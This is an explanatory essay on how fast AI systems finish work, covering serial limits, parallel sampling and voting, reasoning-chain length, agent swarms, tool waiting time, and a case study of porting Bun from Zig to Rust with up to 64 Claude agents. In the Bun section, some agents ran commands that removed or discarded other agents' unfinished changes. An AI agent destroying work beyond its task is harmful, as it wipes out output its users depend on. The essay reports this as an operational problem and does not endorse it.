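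Rule 110 shows how a speed-up can be large but limited. A cell's colour ten steps from now depends on 21 cells in the current row. A table of all 2²¹ patterns, about 2 million entries, lets processors jump ahead ten steps at a time. A table for jumps of 50 steps would need 2¹⁰¹ entries, far too many to store. Memory and processors can make the prediction perhaps ten times faster, even though the problem is inherently serial by the paper's definition.

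Liu and colleagues say that their results apply to the worst case. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though a parallel method solves most examples that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be enough. Predicting where every particle in a room will be in ten seconds is a serial problem, but the temperature and pressure follow from much simpler laws.

A model may also learn a shortcut. In Rule 90, a close relative of Rule 110, a cell turns black when exactly one of its neighbours is black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. A model that learned this pattern could skip the steps in between. On the companion page, Liu and colleagues accept that much of machine learning consists of finding such shortcuts, but argue that some steps will remain once a model has found them all. They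 don't estimate how many would remain for ordinary questions.

Training can also do serial work in advance. Liu and colleagues note that a slow learning process may produce a good way of making decisions that a network can then apply quickly. The conjectures don't rule this out, because they concern methods that must be easy to construct as well as fast to run.

Researchers have begun to measure how many steps models use in practice. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gave a Gemini model planning puzzles of increasing length. When the model succeeded, it wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. At that rate, a 100-step plan needs 4,700 tokens, or 94 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Incorrect answers were often close to the maximum length the model produced. The paper treats the steady ratio as support for the hypothesis,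 but the ratio shows only that this model worked step by step. A different method might have found the same plans in fewer steps.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the finding that the share of tasks AI agents complete rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens they may write in sequence. Each doubling of this token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to the completion rate, but it also doubles the wait unless the model writes faster.

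*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) adopts the hypothesis and argues for models that process their input in order, for tasks such as repeatedly correcting a program. It reports that on current hardware such models spend their time waiting for memory and launching many small kernels, and that beyond reducing those delays, little can be done about running times that grow with the length of the input. Liu and colleagues call for processors with higher clock rates and less data movement, and give Cerebras's wafer-scale chip as an example.

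They apply the hypothesis mainly to problems in P. For harder problems, the number of possibilities to search may matter more than the number of steps that must be done in order, as in the code-breaking that N computers can do N times as fast. Difficult questions often involve both. A mathematician may have dozens of ideas for a proof, each needing a long calculation to test. Extra processors can't shorten each calculation much, but they can test all the ideas at once.

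## Running many attempts at one question in parallel

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Parallel sampling generates N answers at once and selects one. A chip takes hardly any longer to generate a dozen answers than a single one, as with any small batch.

The system can choose among the attempts in four main ways.

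| Method | Answer it returns | What it adds to the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Almost nothing once the last attempt is finished |
| Scoring model | The answer that a separate model rates highest | Time to read and score the attempts |
| Exact checker | One that passes a test, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite | Time to run the test |
| Judge | The answer picked by a model that reads all the attempts | Time to read the attempts and write a verdict |

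*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting over chains of thought. The system samples several chains and picks the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This improved results for all four language models tested, without extra training.

### The chance that one attempt succeeds

If each attempt is right with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

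1 − (1 − p)^N.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

To turn the formula into time, suppose that a perfect checker tests every answer and that all attempts take equally long. N workers make one attempt each, and if all of them fail, they start another round. The average number of rounds is

1 / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

With p = 0.1, the results are:

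| Workers | Chance that a round succeeds | Average rounds | Speed-up | Average attempts made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 | 9.6 | 31 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1.00 | 10 | 100 |

If an attempt takes three minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of success, one worker needs half an hour on average, ten need 4.6 minutes and a hundred need three. Adding more workers can't reduce the time below three minutes, because at least one attempt has to finish. A single worker ten times as fast would also take three minutes on average, but would make ten attempts instead of a hundred.

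If each attempt has probability p of being right, parallel sampling can speed up the search by at most a factor of 1/p, so it saves the most time on questions that a model rarely gets right. With p = 0.5, a hundred workers are only twice as fast as one. With p = 0.001, they are 95 times as fast but still need an average of 10.5 rounds.

Attempts at the same question vary in length. With a checker, the system can stop at the first correct answer, which may arrive well before an average attempt would finish. A full majority vote has to wait for the slowest attempt.

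### Questions differ in difficulty

The formula applies to one question at a time, so a model's average score on a benchmark can't be used as p. Suppose a model always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest. Its average score is 10%, but it solves no more questions with a hundred attempts at each than with one.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how far real models fall short of the simple formula. They generated up to 10,000 attempts per problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%.

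"Large Language Monkeys" also reports results for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real faults in software. The share of problems solved by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If every problem had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each independent attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

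Measuring coverage for k attempts doesn't require a new experiment for every k. If C of the N recorded attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one correct attempt is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With two correct attempts out of 20, a random five include a correct one 45% of the time. Averaging this figure over all problems gives the score known as pass@k.

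Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows the curve

log c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench scores gives about 39% for 25 attempts and 70% for 2,500. Each tenfold increase in attempts would therefore add less than the one before.

This happens because the easy problems run out. If each attempt has probability p of solving a problem, a system needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of solving it. That is seven attempts when p is 0.1, about 700 when p is 0.001, and 70,000 when p is 0.00001. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more computation, and concludes that further progress requires more work on individual answers.

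Several parallel attempts with a weaker model can be cheaper than one attempt with a better model. In Brown and colleagues' tests, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The comparison didn't hold tokens or elapsed time equal. It also counted a problem as solved if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new fault wouldn't have those tests.

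### Choosing without a reliable checker

Most questions have no exact checker. A majority vote then helps only if the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 25 attempts is right 85% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the same vote is right just 15% of the time, and a larger vote would be right even less often. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, the average score stays at 50% however many votes the system counts.

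Attempts can also share an error. If a question contains a misleading phrase, the model may misread it the same way in most attempts, and the wrong answer then wins the vote. The right answer doesn't need a majority to win, though. If it appears in 30% of attempts and the rest are scattered over dozens of different wrong answers, it wins easily.

Brown and colleagues found a wide gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often selection methods choose one. On the competition problems in MATH, the share for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a scoring model, and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

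Even exact checkers make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

Tests that accept wrong answers cause more trouble when correct ones are rare. If a checker passes every correct attempt and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

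p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With f = 0.01, an accepted answer is correct 92% of the time if p is 0.1, but only 9% of the time if p is 0.001. More attempts raise the chance that an answer passes the check, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

A scoring model can also guide attempts in progress. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested this on 500 MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. In one form of beam search, the language model writes 16 first steps, the scoring model keeps the best four, and the language model continues each in four ways. This repeats until the answers are complete. The chips can generate all 16 continuations at once, but they must wait for the scores before starting the next step.

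Beam search beat independent attempts when the budget was small, and it did better on fairly hard questions. On easy questions, more searching made the results worse, apparently because it found answers that the scoring model mistakenly rated highly. Some repeated useless steps, and others were only a step or two long. When the researchers chose the better method for each level of difficulty, 16 attempts did about as well as 64 independent ones. The researchers matched the methods by number of generated answers, not elapsed time.

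### Tests, votes and judges on current models

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing among a model's attempts, using five inexpensive reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, then read all three as a judge and picked one. The researchers also applied other selection rules to the same saved programs, so that only the method of choosing differed.

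| Rule for choosing | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 419 |
| The model judges three attempts | 376 |
| The same judge, but keep the first program if it gives no usable choice | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |

Using the judge gave worse results than a single attempt because it often failed to return a usable choice, which counted as a wrong answer. Keeping the first program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions. Running the programs on the examples in the problem statement worked even better and cost 12–49% less than using the judge.

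On the mathematics problems, which had no examples to run, the judge with the same safeguard got 186 of 292 answers right, while a three-way vote got 182 right and cost 12–21% less. The vote is also quicker because the system only compares final answers, whereas a judge has to read three long answers before writing its verdict.

Yang and colleagues limited total tokens and measured cost in dollars, but didn't compare the methods at equal running time. Using three attempts and a judge raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's maths score from 76.7% to 86.7%, at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with one answer per problem, at about 10 cents each, so a stronger model can be both cheaper and more accurate than several attempts with a weaker one.

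Parallel attempts are harder to use when a model acts in the world, because sending an email or deleting a file can't be undone. So the researchers had each model draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 48.7% to about 51% on office-style tasks in simulated apps. The other four models scored under 14% with a single attempt and often failed to complete the planning procedure.

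### Revising an answer or starting again

A model can also use extra computation to revise its first answer. Revisions have to run one after another, since each is based on the one before.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* compared the two approaches at equal numbers of answers. The researchers trained their model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy then rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system used a vote or a scoring model to choose an answer from the whole sequence instead of returning the last one.

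Revisions narrowly beat independent attempts. On easy questions, it worked best to use the whole budget for revision, which suits answers that are already nearly right. A mixture of revisions and independent attempts worked best on harder questions, perhaps because a fresh attempt can use a completely different approach.

This result would probably reverse if both methods were given the same amount of time. If all answers are equally long, 64 revisions take 64 times as long as 64 parallel attempts. A mixed budget of 128 answers, arranged as eight parallel chains of 16 revisions, still takes 16 times as long as a single answer. If someone is waiting, that is a long delay for a small gain in accuracy.

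Yang and colleagues give a simple condition for when a revision is worthwhile. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only if p is less than r/(r + d). If a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, revising helps only while its first answers are less than 80% accurate.

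In their tests, criticising and revising its own answer raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's mathematics score from 76.7% to 80%, a smaller gain than it got from three attempts and a judge. The same method lowered Qwen3-Next's score from 51.7% to 50%. On the office tasks, reviewing its own work every two steps cut DeepSeek's score from 48.7% to 34.4%.

### One long chain against many short ones

Two studies from May 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about how long a model should reason. One found that a long chain of thought can do as well as exponentially many short ones. The other found that a model's shortest chains are its most accurate.

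In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models two separate networks of connected points and asked which of two end points was connected to a starting point. In their "bridge" networks, each junction has a short route and a long route to the next junction, plus a dead end. The model sees only a shuffled list of connections, so it can't easily tell them apart.

The researchers trained small four-layer models on different kinds of reasoning. Some learned to write only the shortest path, while others learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns. A model that guesses at every junction finds the shortest path through d junctions with probability

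1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)).

With five junctions, this is 1 in 768. The shortest-path model found no valid path in the five-junction test, while the full-search model always succeeded.

Repeated short attempts again followed the formula for independent attempts. A system guessing this way would need about 530 short chains for an even chance of solving a five-junction network, and four times as many for each extra junction. Short chains take less time than a full search, and a program can easily check whether a path is valid, so with several thousand workers, many short chains could finish before one long one. With 20 junctions, though, the expected number of attempts is about 800 billion.

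In a simpler network made of two long paths, short chains do no better than chance. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a method that looks up fewer than about half the points on a path is right exactly half the time. Taking a vote among any number of such attempts doesn't improve the odds. The proof covers methods that look up one point's neighbours at a time, which the researchers use as a simplified model of a chain of thought.

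They then tested three open models with about 32 billion parameters each, including Qwen3-32B. These models needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they did better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. For the small models, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones totaling the same number of tokens. The researchers add that once chains are long enough, more attempts may be the better use of computation. The study compared chain length, number of chains and total tokens, but not elapsed time.

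Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, let models reason for up to about 32,000 tokens. They collected 20 answers to each question and compared the one with the shortest reasoning chain, the one with the longest and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with average reasoning length in brackets.

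| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% (7,100 tokens) | 47.7% (12,300) | 28.9% (19,100) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,800) | 55.5% (11,200) | 37.8% (19,200) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,100) | 68.9% (14,700) | 56.7% (21,900) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% (12,800) | 78.2% (19,000) | 58.9% (24,600) |

These results suggest a way to save time. The system starts k attempts in parallel, stops them all when the first m have finished reasoning, and takes a vote among those m. Hassid and colleagues compared this method with a full vote at equal numbers of attempts, at equal total tokens and by elapsed time.

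With five attempts, stopping once the first one finished made the Nemotron model almost 50% faster than waiting for all five and voting, and about 1.5% more accurate. Stopping once three of the five had finished made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 33% faster than a full vote, also with better accuracy. Adding attempts slows down a full vote because one of them is more likely to run very long, but it speeds up early stopping because one is more likely to be short.

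### Why the two studies disagree

Mirtaheri and colleagues used a task that needs many steps, and either limited the length of the chains or trained models to write short ones. A chain that is too short can't contain all the steps. Hassid and colleagues compared chains that the model had ended on its own. A short chain of this kind usually includes the necessary steps and takes fewer detours. Hassid and colleagues also found that correct chains switch direction less often than wrong ones, judging by words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

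Harder questions still needed more reasoning in Hassid and colleagues' tests. The Nemotron model used an average of 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the maths questions and 16,600 on the hardest third. Within each group, correct answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones. Length therefore partly reflects how difficult a question is and partly whether the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

This also means that cutting a chain off early doesn't turn it into a good short chain, but training on short solutions can help a little. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest of ten solutions to each of 1,000 problems. It scored 57.9% on the maths competitions, compared with 56.3% after training on randomly chosen solutions, and used about 6% fewer tokens.

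*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on several competition problems rose and then fell as its reasoning chains got longer.

### The same comparison measured in seconds

Most of these studies count tokens instead of measuring how long a user waits. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) similarly argues that research on extra reasoning usually optimises computation without considering the whole system that runs the model.

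Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*. They controlled the length of chains with budget forcing, a method described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). The system inserts the end-of-reasoning marker to shorten the reasoning. To lengthen it, the system blocks that marker and can add "Wait" so that the model continues.

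s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 83.3% on MATH problems with one long chain of reasoning of about 2,500 tokens. A vote among parallel chains needed roughly 21,600 tokens in total to reach the same score, almost nine times as many, but finished 1.6 times as fast. The model wrote a single chain at 22.7 tokens per second, which took nearly two minutes. Generating several chains at once produced about 16 times as many tokens per second, which more than made up for the extra tokens.

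Running 16 attempts in parallel instead of one raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points and took almost no extra time. Increasing the number to 64 added little accuracy and slowed the system slightly, because the chip had to read more KV caches. Nothing else was running on the hardware during these tests. On a busy server, the extra attempts would take up places in the batch that other customers could use.

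The best approach also depended on the model. QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason at length, reached 80.1% in 30 seconds with parallel chains, and one long chain took 1.4 times as long. Llama 3.1 8B, which lacks that training, hardly improved with longer chains, so parallel chains were better by both measures.

Speculative decoding uses the same spare arithmetic capacity as parallel attempts, so a system has to divide that capacity between them. Wang and colleagues found that, for models that benefit most from long chains of thought, it was usually better to spend the capacity on drafting. With the two methods combined, s1.1-32B reached 82.3% accuracy within a minute, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% within ten seconds.

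*UniT* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that also produces images. For the same number of generated images, step-by-step refinement beat choosing the best of several independent attempts. The paper still recommends independent attempts when a short wait matters more than quality.

### Dividing one line of reasoning into threads

Each independent attempt repeats the whole job. If a question has separate parts, a model can instead give each part to a different thread and combine the results.

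*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that controls when to do this. The main thread reasons as usual until it writes a "spawn" command with a list of messages. Each message starts a child thread that receives only that message, and all the children write at the same time. When they finish, a "join" step returns their results to the main thread, which continues with its own earlier text and those results, but without the children's full reasoning.

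The time this takes is roughly

work before the split + longest thread + work after it.

Suppose a proof takes 10,000 tokens, of which 8,000 cover four separate cases of equal length. With one thread per case, the longest chain is 4,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the wait falls from 200 seconds to 80, although the total number of tokens is about the same. If one case takes 5,000 tokens and the others 1,000 each, the wait falls only to 140 seconds. Amdahl's law applies here too, and the model also has to estimate in advance how much work each part will take.

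*ThreadWeaver* (2025) uses the same design and lists other kinds of work that can run in parallel, such as trying alternative solutions or checking a partial result while the main reasoning continues. The child threads can't access one another's text before they join, so a discovery in one can't save the others any work.

*Multiverse* (2025) marks parallel blocks inside a piece of reasoning. Each block has several numbered paths, and a path can contain another parallel block. Its instructions for preparing such text require every path to make sense without the others and prohibit linking words such as "then" and "next". Ordinary reasoning rarely has this form, because people and models tend to write each step as a continuation of the last.

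Threads can also cooperate while they write. Hogwild! Inference (2025), cited in *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (2026), uses concurrent attention to let each thread read what the others have written so far. This can prevent repeated work, but the threads need access to one another's caches.

*ParaThinker* (2025) uses parallel lines of thought mainly to improve answers. It argues that a model's reasoning can get stuck on a narrow path, which it calls "Tunnel Vision", and that more tokens on the same path don't help. ParaThinker therefore writes several different lines in parallel and combines them into a final answer. Each line addresses the whole question, so the answer arrives no sooner than it would with one line of the same length, but it can arrive sooner than an equally good answer from a single long line.

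### Agent swarms

The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers a commercial version of this division of labour in its assistant, Kimi. Its model Kimi K2.5 can lead an "agent swarm", dividing a task among as many as 100 sub-agents, which are copies with their own instructions. The sub-agents can make up to 1,500 calls to tools such as web search. Developers don't have to define the sub-agents or their roles in advance.

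Kimi claims that its agent swarm cuts execution time by up to a factor of 4.5 compared with a single agent. It also claims better results, which is a separate benefit because a swarm could find more sources without finishing earlier. Kimi recommends the swarm for work that can be split into parallel tasks, so the 4.5-fold figure shouldn't be expected for a long calculation whose steps must run in order.

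*Kimi K2.5*, an article by the software vendor Morph, measures the gain differently. It reports that the swarm reduces critical steps (the depth of the task) by a factor of 3 to 4.5, and that Moonshot's internal tests found an 80% reduction in running time on broad searches, a fivefold speed-up. Both figures come from Moonshot, the developer, and neither means that the model writes faster.

A 4.5-fold speed-up is far below the 100 sub-agents available. If the run used all 100, Amdahl's law would imply that about 21% of the original work couldn't be divided. The leader has to plan the task before the sub-agents can start and read their reports afterwards.

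When the leader needs every result, a larger swarm is also more likely to be delayed by a slow sub-agent. If each sub-agent has a 1% chance of getting stuck on a slow website, at least one of 100 will get stuck 63% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

*SwarmBench* (2026) measures speedup as the time the steps would take one after another divided by the time the swarm takes. Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share of its work in parallel of all the models tested, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran a slightly smaller share in parallel. *SwarmBench* concludes that how the leader divides the task matters more than how many sub-agents run at once. A good division avoids giving two sub-agents the same work or making one wait for another unnecessarily.

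## From tokens per second to time taken on a whole task

An agent is a model that works in a loop, writing, calling tools and reading the results. For part of each job it writes nothing, because it has to wait while a program compiles, a test suite runs or a person reads its work. The time for the whole task is

task time = tokens written in sequence × time per token + waiting time.

If several copies of the model write at once, only the longest chain of tokens counts toward the writing time. Waiting time includes the time spent on tools, tests, experiments and people, plus the short prefill each time the model reads a new result.

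Suppose an agent writes 120,000 tokens at 50 per second while it repairs a program, and its tests take 20 minutes. The writing takes 40 minutes, so the whole job takes an hour. Chips that were twice as fast would cut the writing to 20 minutes, and so would a model that needed half as many tokens on the original hardware. Tokens per second alone can therefore mislead a customer. A model that needs 60,000 tokens and writes 40 per second finishes writing in 25 minutes, while one that needs 120,000 and writes 60 per second takes about 33 minutes.

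### Waiting for tests

Faster writing doesn't shorten the 20 minutes of tests in the agent's hour. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job.

| Writing speed | Writing | Tests | Whole task | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 40 min | 20 min | 60 min | 33% |
| 125 tokens/s | 16 min | 20 min | 36 min | 56% |
| 500 tokens/s | 4 min | 20 min | 24 min | 83% |
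| 750 tokens/s | 2.7 min | 20 min | 22.7 min | 88% |
| Unlimited | 0 min | 20 min | 20 min | 100% |

Writing ten times as fast cuts the hour to 24 minutes, but no writing speed can cut it below 20, because the tests take that long. At 500 tokens per second, writing another 50% faster saves 80 seconds, while halving the test time saves ten minutes. Test suites can often be split efficiently across machines, so the cheapest way to speed up a fast agent may be to rent more ordinary computers.

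An agent can also start on the next part of the job while the tests run. If the tests fail, it may have to throw that work away, much as speculative decoding discards rejected drafts.

### Clock rates and neurons

The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that the ratio of a GPU's clock speed to the firing rate of synapses, the connections between neurons, means very little, because a GPU does nothing useful in one tick. People who expect AI to think millions of times faster than humans sometimes rely on this ratio, since a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second and synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times. On an A100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that uses the hardware efficiently takes around 100 microseconds.

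At 100 microseconds per multiplication, a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer would need 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 50 tokens per second. That was a fair estimate for services that kept their chips busy, but a provider that accepts idle arithmetic units can make each multiplication faster. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which gives about 1,100 tokens per second. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier, at up to 750 tokens per second, is already much closer to that speed than to 50.

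The post also compares total arithmetic. It estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, similar to an H100, and that a large model's forward pass takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations. A brain would therefore have the capacity to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and the post concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But this compares only capacity, and nobody can use a brain to run a language model. The post also suggests that AIs collectively would be faster than humans if they did far more arithmetic in total. By that standard, a second data centre would make every AI think faster, even though no single answer would arrive sooner.

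Commenters on the post disagreed about how fast specialized hardware could be. One proposed building a separate multiplier for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. They estimated that it could run one to two million times as fast as the brain. Another objected that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole chip could tick only about 300,000 times a second. Splitting the machine into many chips with their own clocks avoids the slow shared clock, but the signals for each token still have to cross the same distance.

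### Why a token is not a unit of thought

Erdil builds on Steinhardt's estimates for splitting matrices across chips. Steinhardt calculated that a forward pass could take about 0.7 milliseconds on A100s. He compared this with the roughly 250 milliseconds a person takes to read a word, which makes the model about 350 times as fast.

The two figures compare a model producing one token of an answer with a person reading. The gap is wider if both are given a text to read, because a model processes its whole prompt at once. PaLM 540B processed 2,048 tokens in 0.29 seconds on 64 chips, and a person reading four words a second would need several minutes. For writing, a participant in the discussion of *Processor clock speeds* guessed that 50 tokens per second is about 20 words per second, compared with perhaps one word per second for someone typing quickly. By the same conversion, 750 tokens per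 second is 300 words per second.

These ratios don't measure how fast a model thinks compared with a person. A chess player can think for a minute and then write down a three-character move. A model may need hundreds of tokens of reasoning to choose the same move, or it may choose it in a single pass. At 50 tokens per second, the Gemini model in the planning puzzles described earlier would need nearly a second for each step of its plan, and a person who could see the answer might be just as quick.

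A model with a fixed number of layers does about the same amount of computation for "the" as for a digit that determines the result of a calculation, although computation per token increases as the context gets longer. Models also differ in how they split text into tokens and how much they write before answering. A model that writes twice as many tokens per second may take just as long on a task because it uses twice as many tokens for each step.

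### Time to finish the same task

A more useful comparison is how long a person and a model each take to finish the same job to the same standard. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds* claimed that AI has been far faster than humans at every task it has managed. A reply gave chess as a counterexample. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if they had orders of magnitude more time. IBM's Deep Blue was then about as strong as world champion Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer.

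Most experiments on programming compare people with AI tools to people without them, so they measure how long the person and the model take together. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In controlled trials, developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. In a field study with tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI on their own projects. The models could produce text faster than these developers could type, but the developers also had to explain what they wanted, wait for the result, read it and correct it.

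The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that a task can take longer even when the tools write quickly.

### Faster workers and more workers

A company with money for ten times as much computing could run ten agents, or might be able to buy one that writes ten times as fast. Suppose each job again takes 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of tests. Agents can't split a job, but an agent can start another job while tests run, and there are enough machines to run several sets of tests at once.

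| Workforce | One job | Ten separate jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 60 min | 420 min |
| Ten ordinary agents | 60 min | 60 min |
| One agent ten times as fast | 24 min | 60 min |

On ten separate jobs, the fast agent ties with the ten ordinary ones. It takes an hour, writing for 40 minutes and then waiting 20 more for the last set of tests. It would take four hours if it had to finish each job before starting the next. On a single job, the fast agent finishes in 24 minutes, while nine of the ordinary agents have nothing to do.

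Ten agents also have to avoid interfering with one another. One fast agent doesn't have to brief other agents, but its context grows as it does more of the work, and a long context slows its writing. Speed can also be expensive, and no provider sells unlimited speed, whereas a company can usually add agents until it runs out of separate work to give them.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, and now works at Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes translating 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

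The job was unusually well suited to being split among many agents. The Zig program had 1,448 files, and each could serve as the exact specification for one Rust file. Bun also had a large set of tests written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Before the agents started, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. The agents then wrote a list of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, so that separate agents would make compatible choices.

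The work on each file was still sequential. One agent wrote a change, then two others checked it for faults in parallel, and a fourth applied their corrections. Adding groups of agents let the system handle more files at once, but only faster agents could shorten the cycle for each file.

The agents also interfered with one another. Early on, some ran commands that temporarily removed or discarded other agents' unfinished changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner used four copies, each shared by 16 agents. He told them not to run the compiler or any other slow command while writing. Even so, one slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes.

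Writing the code took a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. According to Sumner's log, commits on 4 May added nearly 800,000 lines, compared with about a million in the final change. None of the first draft worked. Most of the remaining time went on making the program run, passing the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor, and cleaning up the code.

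Some of the tests took more than a minute, and others used up the machine's disk space or network connections. For the final checks, the project divided its Linux tests into 60 parts. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later all the tests passed on Linux.

Sumner reports 690 million output tokens, or about 730 per second if spread evenly over the 11 days. Sumner doesn't give the model's writing speed, but if each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, an average of about 15 would have been writing at once, well below the peak of 64 agents. Some of the others would have been reading or waiting for tools, and some of the time fewer than 64 were running, but the totals don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

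A single agent at 50 tokens per second would have needed 160 days to write that many tokens. At 750 per second, the writing alone would have taken 10.6 days, nearly as long as the whole port, and the agent would also have had to wait for tests. It might have written fewer tokens, since it wouldn't have needed to bring other agents up to date. But even a very fast agent would have struggled to match the 64 working on this job.

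Most users didn't get the new program when it was merged on 14 May. Claude Code adopted it in mid-June. On 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the first official Bun release in Rust was still available only as a preview. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced.

### Code that waits for reviewers

In most companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it is merged into the main program. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

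The company roughly reached its target after ten months, as active developers went from making 21.2 requests a month to 44.3. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%.

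The total number of requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. If every request had needed as much attention as before, each reviewer would have had to spend about twice as long reviewing. Even a smaller mismatch creates a queue if it lasts, and a faster model would lengthen that queue. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 requests a day and 110 arrive. After 20 working days, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait two days.

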